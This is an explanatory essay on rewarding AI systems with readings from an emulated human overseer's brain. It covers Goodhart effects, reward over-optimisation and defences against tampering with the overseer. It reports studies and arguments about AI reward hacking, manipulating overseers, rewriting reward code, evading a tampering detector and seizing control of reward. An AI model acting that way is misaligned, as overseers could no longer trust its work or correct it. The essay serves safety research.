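| Kim and colleagues | Noticed robot errors | Known robot errors in an earlier study |
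| Santaniello and colleagues | Quality of play | Ten near-optimal programs |
| Harada and Oseki | Positive sentences | Existing sentiment labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Satisfaction with an image | The participants' button presses |

Using tasks with a known right answer is sensible for testing whether a signal exists. But a person needs only a goal and a view of the room to notice that a robot has turned the wrong way, so we learn very little from it about what that person cares about. Only the experiment in the last row involves a personal judgment, and there the decoder's target was the judgment the person had already stated.

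The case for reading an emulated accountant's brain depends on the brain signal sometimes being right when the accountant's answer is wrong, and none of these experiments tested that. Researchers could test it without an emulation by giving living accountants a long queue of letters, some with wrong figures and some with bad news, and recording both their verdicts and their brain activity. They could then train one AI on the verdicts alone and another on the verdicts plus the brain signal, and count the wrong figures in the letters each AI writes. They should also count how often each AI hides bad news, since adding the brain signal could easily reduce the wrong figures while making the AI hide bad news more often.

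## How the signal fails when an AI optimises it

The outcome of that experiment would depend on how long the training continued. A signal can improve an AI's letters early in training and make them worse later, because training changes which letters the accountant sees. The signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. A proxy tends to stop tracking its target once something optimises it hard. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975.

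### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure fails when it is optimised. Suppose the trainers reward an AI for writing letters that leave the emulated accountant calm, as measured by a decoder for unease.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The reading reflects the letter's real quality plus some error, such as the effect of the accountant's fond memory of another client with the same surname. Picking the letter with the best reading selects for both quality and error, so the chosen letter will usually be worse than its reading suggests.

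In extremal Goodhart, optimisation produces letters unlike any the trainers used to establish that calm goes with quality. Among ordinary letters, the calming ones may well contain fewer wrong figures, but the most calming text possible might be a page so dull that the accountant stops taking it in. The decoder may be inaccurate for such a page if it is a simplification that fits only ordinary letters, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. Or the decoder may be accurate, but calm may no longer go with quality, because a drowsy accountant stays calm even when the figures are wrong.

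Causal Goodhart occurs when two things are correlated but raising one doesn't raise the other. Careful human writers check their figures and tend to lay them out in neat tables, so a neat table reassures an accountant who has read a lot of letters. An AI can add the table without checking the figures. Manheim and Garrabrant's most direct example is a teacher who changes the grades, and the equivalent here would be an AI altering the accountant's brain.

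Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. Suppose the AI has learned to prefer finishing quickly, and knows that the trainers keep whichever version leaves the accountant calmest. It can learn which lines the accountant skims and guess on those. Sometimes the reward itself creates the conflict. In a story about colonial India, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Similarly, an AI could earn reward by raising the accountant's hopes before it delivers anything.

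### Picking the best of a thousand

The effect of noise is the simplest of these to calculate. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 letters and the trainers keep the one with the highest reading. A letter's true value V has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reading adds an independent error X with the same mean and variance, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The reading U = V + X then has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reading averages about 4.6.

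To find out how much of that is real, the trainers can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove in a more general form:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

Value and error have equal variances, so about half of the winning letter's reading is error and the letter is worth only about 2.3. With perfect readings, the winning letter would have been worth 3.24.

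The winning letter is therefore as extreme in its errors as in its merits. If the errors are random, the client only misses out on a somewhat better letter. But if most of the error comes from the accountant's dislike of bad news, the winning letter is more than two standard deviations gentler about bad news than the average one, and the client may not realise that the claim failed.

Averaging over more overseers reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose half the error variance is common to all of them, and the trainers average 100 readings. The unshared half shrinks from 0.5 to 0.005 and the shared half stays at 0.5, so the total is 0.505. The winning letter is then worth 3.24/√1.505, or about 2.6.

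| Who reads the 1,000 letters | Winning reading | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 100 overseers, half the error variance shared | 3.98 | 2.64 |
| 100 overseers, no shared error | 3.26 | 3.22 |
| One overseer with no error | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Adding overseers beyond 100 helps very little, because even an infinite number would raise the value only to 2.65. Copies of a single accountant do worse, because they share every error except the random noise.

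Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, by using Bayes' theorem. Both are right, because the trainers can use Bayes' theorem to expect 2.3 instead of 4.6 and avoid disappointment, but if every letter's reading is equally noisy, they will still pick the same letter. The effect never makes further searching harmful. The best of a million letters has a reading of about 6.9 and a value of about 3.4, up from 2.3.

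### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

That reassurance depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. Height is light-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

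Each reading is the sum of value and error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the value is not, an enormous reading almost certainly comes from an enormous error, and the letter's value could be anything. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for higher and higher readings eventually yields letters that are no better than average.

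They also show that heavy tails defeat the usual safeguard in RLHF, the penalty for drifting away from the original AI. The average drift over the AI's answers is called the KL divergence. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². The AI could write exactly as before, except that one letter in 100 has an error above 1,000. This raises the average reading by more than 10, with a divergence of about 0.08. If instead one letter in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average reading still rises by more than 10, but the divergence drops to about 0.00015. So the AI's reward can rise without limit with almost no penalty, while nearly all its letters stay the same. With normally distributed errors of variance 1, even the one-in-100 version would need a divergence of about 5,000.

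If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty enough can raise the true value to any level. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. A guided search for high-scoring text did find a string that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. But the original AI was so unlikely to write this string that producing it once in 100 answers would mean a divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

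Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose a reading is exact for very good and very bad letters, but for middling ones, within one standard deviation of the average, it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The reading is unbiased at every level of quality, yet the highest readings come almost entirely from middling letters, because the errors are more spread out than the true values. Kwa and colleagues use this example to show that unbiased, light-tailed errors are not enough. The accountant's readings could have a similar problem, since the accountant can hardly mistake a superb or dreadful letter, but mood and taste may decide how a middling one feels.

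El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also attribute the outcome to the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where error and value are not independent.

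A neuron can fire only so fast, so a decoder that adds up firing rates has a maximum output. That helps, since a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, as Kwa and colleagues note. But most of the numbers in training would come from a model that predicts the reading, and its output has no maximum unless the trainers impose one. With a maximum, however, all unease above some level counts the same, so the AI has no reason to treat a ruinous mistake as worse than a serious one.

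### Over-optimisation in trained reward models

In RLHF experiments, true quality rises and then falls as optimisation continues, which noise alone would not produce. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one.

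They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original AI. When they generated n answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the gold score R followed the curve

$$R = d\,(a - c\,d)$$

where a and c depend on the small model. The score peaks at d = a/2c, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The team fitted this curve on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the curve was

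$$R = d\,(a - c\,\log d)$$

which also rises and then falls.

According to Gao and colleagues, noise makes the gold score climb more slowly than the small model's score from the start. They attribute the eventual decline, governed by c, mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the answers become unlike anything the small model learned from. Larger reward models had a smaller c. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because the GPT-3-era models in the experiment weren't capable of it, so more capable AIs could depart from these curves.

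Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the AI directly on preferences. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation.

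Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

so K should grow only as fast as log M. In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed the square root of log M closely. That is a very slow rate of growth, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by about 40%. They conclude that reward optimisation resembles a simple selection task much like the one with the 1,000 letters.

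An emulation could supply millions of comparisons, but its operators would soon reach these diminishing returns. Such experiments also exclude one source of error by design, because they treat the gold model as correct by definition. In the proposal, the accountant's brain reading replaces the gold model, and that reading can include unease that has nothing to do with the figures. More data brings the predictor closer to the reading but does not correct this error.

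### Stimuli that drive neurons past their usual range

An optimiser can damage the link between a brain signal and its meaning only if it can change the signal a lot. Neuroscientists have shown that they can do this in some parts of the brain by designing images and choosing sentences to change the signal.

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT matched neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area in monkeys, to units in an artificial network that recognises objects. They then used the network to design images meant to make chosen neurons fire as much as possible. The images didn't look like natural objects. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they made the neurons about 40% more active than natural images did. Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys' brain cells* reports that at 40 of the 59 sites tested, the designed images produced more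 activity than any picture of a real object. In many cases the team could also excite one neuron while barely affecting its neighbours.

According to MIT News, the model was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural images, but only about 54% accurate for the designed ones. So an optimiser can push part of a brain past its normal range without a good model of that brain. The drop in accuracy is also a small example of extremal Goodhart, since optimisation led to images where the model's predictions were much less reliable.

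Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, ran a similar experiment with people and sentences. They scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, and used the internal representations of GPT2-XL, a language model, to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the brain's language network. The predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.38, and noise in the data limited any model to about 0.56. They then searched 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest, and showed them to new people.

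In three new participants, the "drive" sentences produced 85.7% more activity than ordinary sentences and the "suppress" sentences 97.5% less. The size of the effect depended heavily on the method. When four other people read the sentences grouped by type instead of mixed together, the figures were 12.9% more and 56.6% less. The team also edited random sentences step by step to raise or lower activity. The edited sentences raised it by 57% but failed to lower it, probably because many of them had turned into something like word lists.

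The drive sentences were not good writing. One was "Turin loves me not, nor will." The suppress sentences were bland, such as "We were sitting on the couch." Activity in this network depended most on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. An AI rewarded for raising that activity would learn to write odd, half-broken sentences, and one rewarded for keeping it low would write as blandly as possible. The second outcome is more plausible for the accountant, whose unease the AI is trying to lower.

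Later studies extended these methods. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, researchers used the firing rate of a macaque's neuron as the score, without a model of the neuron. An optimiser proposed images, the macaque saw each one for a tenth of a second, and the optimiser used the scores to produce the next batch. This is close to training an AI on a live brain signal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes images designed to make macaque visual neurons either as active or as quiet as possible. In the visual cortex of mice, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compares designed images with controls that were closer, pixel by pixel, to a neuron's ideal image than the designed images were. The controls produced only 55% as much activity, so the optimiser had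 found specific features that a general resemblance doesn't capture. In humans, *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* tests images designed with a generator and an encoding model to produce a chosen pattern of brain activity.

These experiments concern seeing and reading, and provide little direct evidence about valuation. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* comes closest. It applies the method to encoding models of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and valuation, and designs images to raise the amygdala's predicted response. Real responses may not match the predictions, particularly because encoding models such as TRIBE v2 are much less accurate below the cortex. Valuation circuits also depend on needs, memories and expectations, so no single image is likely to work for everyone, and one that works once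 may lose its effect as the brain comes to expect it.

Still, valuation circuits can respond strongly to things that do people little good, as the smoker's response to the kiosk shows. Nobody has tested whether a business letter could produce such a response, or how far its wording would have to depart from a normal letter's to do so.

### How an emulation makes the search easier

People designing these stimuli had to use rough models or trial and error on living animals. An optimiser with access to an emulation would not face these limits, because it would have a complete model of its target.

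If the emulation's equations are smooth, or somebody substitutes a smooth approximation, the optimiser can calculate how much each change to the text would raise the reading. This calculation, called a gradient, is also used to train neural networks. The optimiser makes a small change in the direction that raises the reading fastest, recalculates, and repeats. Even without gradients, it could try a million versions of a letter on an emulated accountant. Restoring the accountant to the same saved state before each version prevents the boredom or suspicion that a living accountant would feel by the fiftieth.

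Restoring the emulation to the same state every time creates another weakness, because an AI can learn the quirks of that one moment. If the accountant was hungry, the AI might learn to write longer letters to clients in the restaurant trade. Varying the states during training would be safer.

The trainers can withhold the gradients. Reinforcement learning needs only the final number, so the AI never has to see inside the emulation. This would help less than one might hope, because the trainers will also build a reward model to predict the readings, and an optimiser can calculate gradients through that. The model in the monkey experiment was good enough to optimise against, even though it was only about 54% accurate on the designed images.

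### Approval of appearances

A more basic objection, which applies even if the AI never finds an unusual stimulus, is that a brain can react only to what reaches it. Suppose an emulated accountant reads a letter promising a refund of £4,310 but doesn't open the client's file. In one version of the case the file gives the same figure, and in another it gives £3,410. If the emulation starts from the same state with the same random numbers, every neuron does exactly the same thing in both versions, so no decoder reading the brain can detect the mistake.

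A neural reward therefore still depends on appearances. It favours letters that seem good to the accountant, whether or not they are, while ordinary RLHF favours letters that the accountant says are good.

Byrnes develops a broader objection of this kind in *Reward Function Design*. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible actions and the state of the world. Under such a reward, punishing an AI for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught lying, and Byrnes expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught. Each small violation that goes unnoticed earns reward, so the AI comes to favour such violations and might eventually copy itself out of the laboratory in secret. Byrnes is mainly concerned with a future AI that learns as brains do, but he thinks the argument applies equally to language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from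 reinforcement learning.

Byrnes contrasts these rewards with human social drives, which he believes depend partly on what the learner is thinking. People can feel proud merely by imagining how a friend would see them. Byrnes's argument therefore requires a view inside the learner, but a reward read from an emulated brain gives a view inside the judge. The AI's thoughts affect the accountant's unease only if somebody shows them to the accountant. Trainers could display the AI's written reasoning, or a decoder's account of its internal state, beside each letter. The accountant could then react to a plan to mislead the client, though training would also start to reward the AI for reasoning that merely looks innocent.

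The case for brain readings survives in a narrower form. The accountant's rating is based on the state of their brain, which is based on what they perceived, and information about the letter's true value V can only be lost along the way. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

$$I(V; \text{rating}) \le I(V; \text{brain state}) \le I(V; \text{perception})$$

The objection concerns the right-hand end of this chain, since a brain can't reveal more than its owner perceived. But a rating can reveal much less than the brain state does. The accountant who half-noticed a wrong figure and said "fine" had information that the rating left out. Detecting the accountant's involuntary doubt could recover that information, if the decoder can distinguish doubt from discomfort at bad news.

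How useful the signal is depends on how many mistakes people half-notice. Suppose that, out of every 100 wrong figures, the accountant reports 60, half-notices 15 and misses 25. An AI that stops making the mistakes the rating penalises still makes 40. If the trainers also penalise the half-noticed ones, it makes 25. That is an improvement if the AI corrects the mistakes instead of disguising them, but the accountant's unease fades either way, so the trainers can't tell from the signal which has happened.

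### What trainers could do about it

The most general remedy is to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* points out that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimising too hard leads away from them. One way to stay close to typical outputs is to pick at random from the better options that a trusted system would produce anyway. With the 1,000 letters, the trainers could choose at random from the best 1% instead of taking the top one. The chosen letter would be worth about 1.9 on average instead of 2.3, but no letter would become more than 100 times as likely as before. A letter that the original AI would write once in ten million attempts would now appear at most once in 100,000.

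Knowing when to stop is harder. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit. Byrnes doubts that switching off learning at a set time would work, calling it too crude, and warns that stopping too soon causes other problems. Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for how fast the KL budget should grow with the data, but it applies to the gap between the reading and its predictor. To track the gap between the reading and the truth, the trainers can check a sample of letters against the clients' files during training. They can stop when the number of wrong figures starts to rise, but this works only for qualities that somebody can check.

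Choosing more varied overseers helps more than adding more of them. In the earlier calculation, 100 accountants who shared half their error variance found a letter worth 2.6. Ten people who shared a fifth of their error variance would find one worth about 2.9. The trainers might therefore add a client, a tax inspector and someone who likes blunt prose, though they would first have to put everyone's readings on a common scale.

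Trainers could also require several signals to agree, for instance by using the lowest one as the reward. This is a strong defence against heavy-tailed errors if the signals' errors are independent, because an error that occurs in one signal once in a million letters would occur in two at once only once in a trillion. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which groups of reward models, called ensembles, reduced over-optimisation, though the title of one study says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Signals from a single brain are probably less independent than that, since they all depend on what the same person perceived. Requiring agreement also means that any one signal can block a letter, so including displeasure will block honest letters about failed claims.

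Fresh readings during training deal with part of the problem. The trainers pause, collect the accountant's reactions to the AI's latest letters, retrain the reward model on them, and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same distance d into k such rounds adds

$$c\,d\,\log k$$

to the final gold score. This assumes that a and c stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. By their calculation it reduces the extremal part of the problem, the part that c describes, but leaves the regressional part alone. An emulation would make fresh readings cheap, which may be its clearest advantage over living overseers. But if the accountant has a soft spot for neat tables, fresh readings will teach the reward model about it more accurately.

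Finally, the trainers could keep one signal out of training and use it as an alarm. For example, they might reward calm and monitor the circuits that detect errors without training on them. If the accountant gets calmer while those circuits become more active, the AI is probably learning to soothe. The monkey experiment is encouraging because it showed that the activity of even neighbouring neurons can diverge when an optimiser targets only one of them.

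Such an alarm becomes less reliable each time the trainers act on it. If they train ten AIs and keep the one with the best held-out reading, they can expect that reading to be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, partly because of error. They could use the alarm only to decide whether to stop, not to choose between AIs. Even then, it would miss the £4,310 refund, because somebody has to open the client's file to detect that mistake.

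## Keeping the AI from altering the overseer's brain

Overseer tampering means raising the reward by altering the overseer's brain, or the reading of it, instead of doing better work. Checking the AI's work against source records catches a mistake only if the AI hasn't altered the records too, and an AI that can alter records might also alter the overseer who checks them. Living overseers already face some of this risk, but an emulated overseer faces more because its brain is data on a computer.

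### Where the reward can rise without better work

The AI's reward depends on a series of steps. The AI writes a letter, and the letter has effects in the world, such as a client claiming a refund. The accountant perceives only a small part of this, usually the letter and perhaps the file. That perception produces a valuation state, a decoder turns the state into a number, and software passes the number to the AI as reward. The AI can raise the number by doing better work, but it can get the same reward by interfering with a later step.

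Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, draw a similar chain for a person who rewards a robot with a remote control. They mark three places where the robot's actions could have an unintended influence, and their hypothetical examples have close equivalents for an emulated accountant:

| What the AI influences | Example with a living person | Equivalent with an emulated accountant |
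|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | A robot bangs its head on a wall to press its own reward button | Replacing the reading with a higher number |
| The person | An AI supplies a drug that makes its supervisor approve of anything | Turning up a valuation circuit |
| What the person observes | An AI plants news stories about how much it has improved the world | Changing the file that the accountant checks |

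The AI can also influence the person slowly, through ordinary experience. If it sends the accountant 400 friendly, accurate letters about easy cases, the accountant may gradually stop checking them, and a careless letter could then go unnoticed. A security log would contain nothing unusual, because nobody has touched the emulation's files.

It is hard to say whether this counts as tampering, because a reliable human colleague has the same effect, and the accountant may be right to check that colleague less. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines tampering relative to conditions that the designers assume will hold, such as the AI leaving the reward's source code alone. For a brain, the trainers would have to specify which changes to it are acceptable. They might want the accountant to learn tax law from the letters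 but not to grow fond of the AI, and no program can easily check that.

One of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios is an argument for reading the brain. A robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. The owner gives rewards with a remote control that requires their fingerprint and sends an encrypted signal, but neither precaution helps, because the owner really does press the button. A brain reading would show the owner's distress. But it would have to measure the right state, because a reward based on relief would increase each time the robot spared a record.

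### Why an emulation is more exposed

Somebody would need a drug or surgery to change a living accountant's valuation circuits directly, and the accountant's colleagues would probably notice. In an emulation, a synapse's strength is a number in memory that any program with write access can change. The emulated accountant would feel nothing during the change. If the operators start every reading from the same saved state, a single edit to that state also affects every later copy.

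Experiments on living brains show how strongly such a change could affect behavior. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats became so absorbed in pressing that they forgot to eat and sleep. People can respond similarly. A 1986 case report by Russell Portenoy and colleagues describes a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. At times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family.

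Such cases show that an outside current can drive the brain's reward circuits without anything good happening. They are weaker evidence about pleasure, because bar pressing measures how hard an animal will work, which is closer to Berridge's "wanting" than to "liking". An AI that drove the accountant's circuits this way might not even make the accountant happy.

AI researchers borrowed the term "wireheading" from these experiments and use it for more than one thing. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) distinguishes self-delusion, where an AI feeds itself false observations, from corrupting the reward generator, where it changes the people whose values are supposed to guide it. The rat pressed a bar to stimulate its own brain, whereas an AI with an emulated overseer would be stimulating the brain of that overseer, the accountant.

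The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI that has the goal of making people smile and achieves it by putting electrodes in their facial muscles. Rewarding the AI for happiness read from the brain would prevent this, because forcing people to smile doesn't make them happy. But Bostrom also describes an AI that has the goal of making people happy and achieves it by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. A brain reading wouldn't prevent that, because the electrodes really do produce the brain state that earns the reward.

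### When an AI has a reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues say that an AI has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises the reward it observes. To find such goals, they draw diagrams of what influences what. If no path runs from the AI's action through the overseer's brain to the reward, the AI has no instrumental goal to alter the brain. If there is such a path, the AI may have that goal, but the diagram can't confirm it.

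Their running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine the reward:

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but the settings start out wrong and reward rocks. Visiting the user corrects them. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares, and an agent that simply maximises reward will set both to +1 and collect everything. The same problem arises when a person supplies the reward. Everitt and Hutter prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, any course of events with the maximum reward at every step is optimal, whatever corruption produced that reward.

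Hibbard proposes preventing self-delusion by defining an AI's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations. In one toy example, the AI scores a point whenever its action matches a hidden variable. It can work out the variable 99% of the time from genuine observations, but if it fakes them it has to guess and is right only half the time, so it doesn't fake them. Hibbard compares this to a person who turns down an addictive drug because they care about their health, family and work, and foresee that the drug would make them neglect these.

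This remedy doesn't protect the overseer, because the accountant's valuation state is a real feature of the world. An AI with the goal of raising it can do so by altering the accountant's brain, without deluding itself. An accurate model of the brain would even help the AI choose what to change. Hibbard therefore deals separately with the corruption of human values, by having people at one time judge outcomes at another time.

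### Would a trained AI care about its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with its reward however carefully people chose what to reward. They explain the argument for a general audience in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera shows the number to an agent, which treats it as reward. The agent's experience fits two theories equally well, that reward is the number on the box and that reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, and the agent then has reason to control what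 the camera sees.

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out five assumptions behind the argument:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming theories about where its reward comes from.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the theory its designers intended.
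- Experiments to test the theories are cheap.
- The agent can gain enough power to secure its reward against human interference.

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler theory than one about computers on Earth. The fifth assumption affects how bad the outcome is. An agent that could protect its camera indefinitely could always use more energy to guard against threats, from asteroids to people, and would leave none for human survival.

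An emulated accountant is at greater risk of interference than the magic box. The box was right about the world, so the agent would have a reason to interfere only if it misread the designers' intention. With a neural reward signal, the trainers have chosen to reward the accountant's state itself, so even an AI that understood its training perfectly would have a reason to alter the accountant.

The main reply to such arguments is that training may not produce an AI that cares about reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Turner argues that the policy-gradient methods common in training language models won't generally produce one. As in shard theory, reward strengthens the thinking that came before it, so an AI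 rewarded for writing good letters might simply want to write good letters.

Cohen answers that some tasks require an agent to work out its goal as it goes. Such an agent has to treat some observation as evidence about the goal, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that anything could become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to.

Neither side has settled what a highly capable AI would want, but they agree more than the exchange suggests. Turner's account also predicts trouble if tampering is ever rewarded during training. An AI that stumbles on a way to raise the accountant's reading, and is rewarded for it, will become more likely to do it again, whether or not it has any concept of reward. Whichever side is right, trainers have good reason to prevent tampering from being rewarded.

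### What AI systems have done so far

Early evidence from language models showed that tampering was possible but rare. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code for its own reward. The model rewrote the code in well under 1% of trials, though nobody had trained it to do so.

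Manipulating people was easier to learn. Also in 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. Averaging over many overseers could easily hide this. In April 2025, in a milder case involving real users, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company traced part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

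More recently, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes a model act on what it believes its grader rewards. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task where they had to choose between finishing it and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

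| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

So the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on the preferences it attributed to the grader. Training on cheating had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b. Versions that had learned to cheat on tests shifted their behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

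These experiments measured how far models follow a grader, not whether they would alter one, and safety training might have changed the results. Still, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that shares its developers' goals, as long as the grader and the developers agree. Trainers who saw only good letters couldn't tell which kind of model they had. If the grader were an accountant's brain, a model that follows its grader would have a reason to influence that brain as soon as it found a way.

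AI systems are also already very good at changing people's minds with words. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Although a letter-writing AI isn't instructed to persuade, as those systems were, rewarding it for the reader's approval still favours persuasion, and an overseer may read its writing all day.

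### Locks and integrity checks

The obvious defence is to keep the AI away from the emulation. The operators could run the emulated accountant on a separate computer whose only connection accepts letters and sends back numbers. They could also keep a reference copy of the emulation's saved state offline and compare the working copy with it before each session. These are ordinary security measures and cost little.

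A running brain is harder to check, because it is supposed to change as it reads. But operators can replay an emulation's session, which they can't do with a living brain. If they log the session's random numbers, they can rerun it from the reference copy on a different machine, and the two runs should match exactly. They don't have to replay every reading. If something has tampered with 500 readings and the operators replay a random 1% of all readings, the chance of missing all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

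How the trainers respond to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a tampering detector for agents in a simulated 3D world. On an agent that had never trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But when they ended an agent's episodes early each time the detector fired, the agent eventually learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. They suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an AI, but warn that the AI may already have learned to evade it by then. An exact replay should be harder to evade than a trained detector, but it is still safer to stop the run when a replay check fails than to penalize the AI.

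Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. The operators also can't block the letter as a route of influence, because the accountant has to read it. If the letter changes the accountant, exactly the same change will occur in the replay, so the check won't detect a problem.

Cohen proposes a design that accepts this risk. A human operator sits in a sealed room with an AI that can only display text and that maximizes only the reward it gets before the operator leaves. The AI might still manipulate the operator, but Cohen says on Hear This Idea that the damage would be "limited to the brain of the operator". Accepting that damage makes sense if the aim is to protect the rest of the world, but it doesn't help trainers who need the operator's brain as their measure of value.

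### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues try to remove the incentive to tamper instead of the opportunity. In ordinary training, the AI takes an action and gets feedback on that same action, so it can be rewarded for an action that corrupts the feedback. In decoupled approval, the AI picks two actions independently, carries out one, and asks the overseer about the other. It learns only from the overseer's answer. The overseer judges how desirable an action is overall, including its later consequences, so the AI doesn't have to plan for future rewards.

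Suppose the AI can either write an honest letter, which the accountant would rate 1, or tamper, which the accountant would rate 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever reading the accountant gives next. In ordinary training, tampering therefore scores 10 and the letter scores 1. Under decoupled approval, if the true approval of a proposal k is δ(k) and the corruption is c, the average reading is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reading} \mid k] = \delta(k) + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

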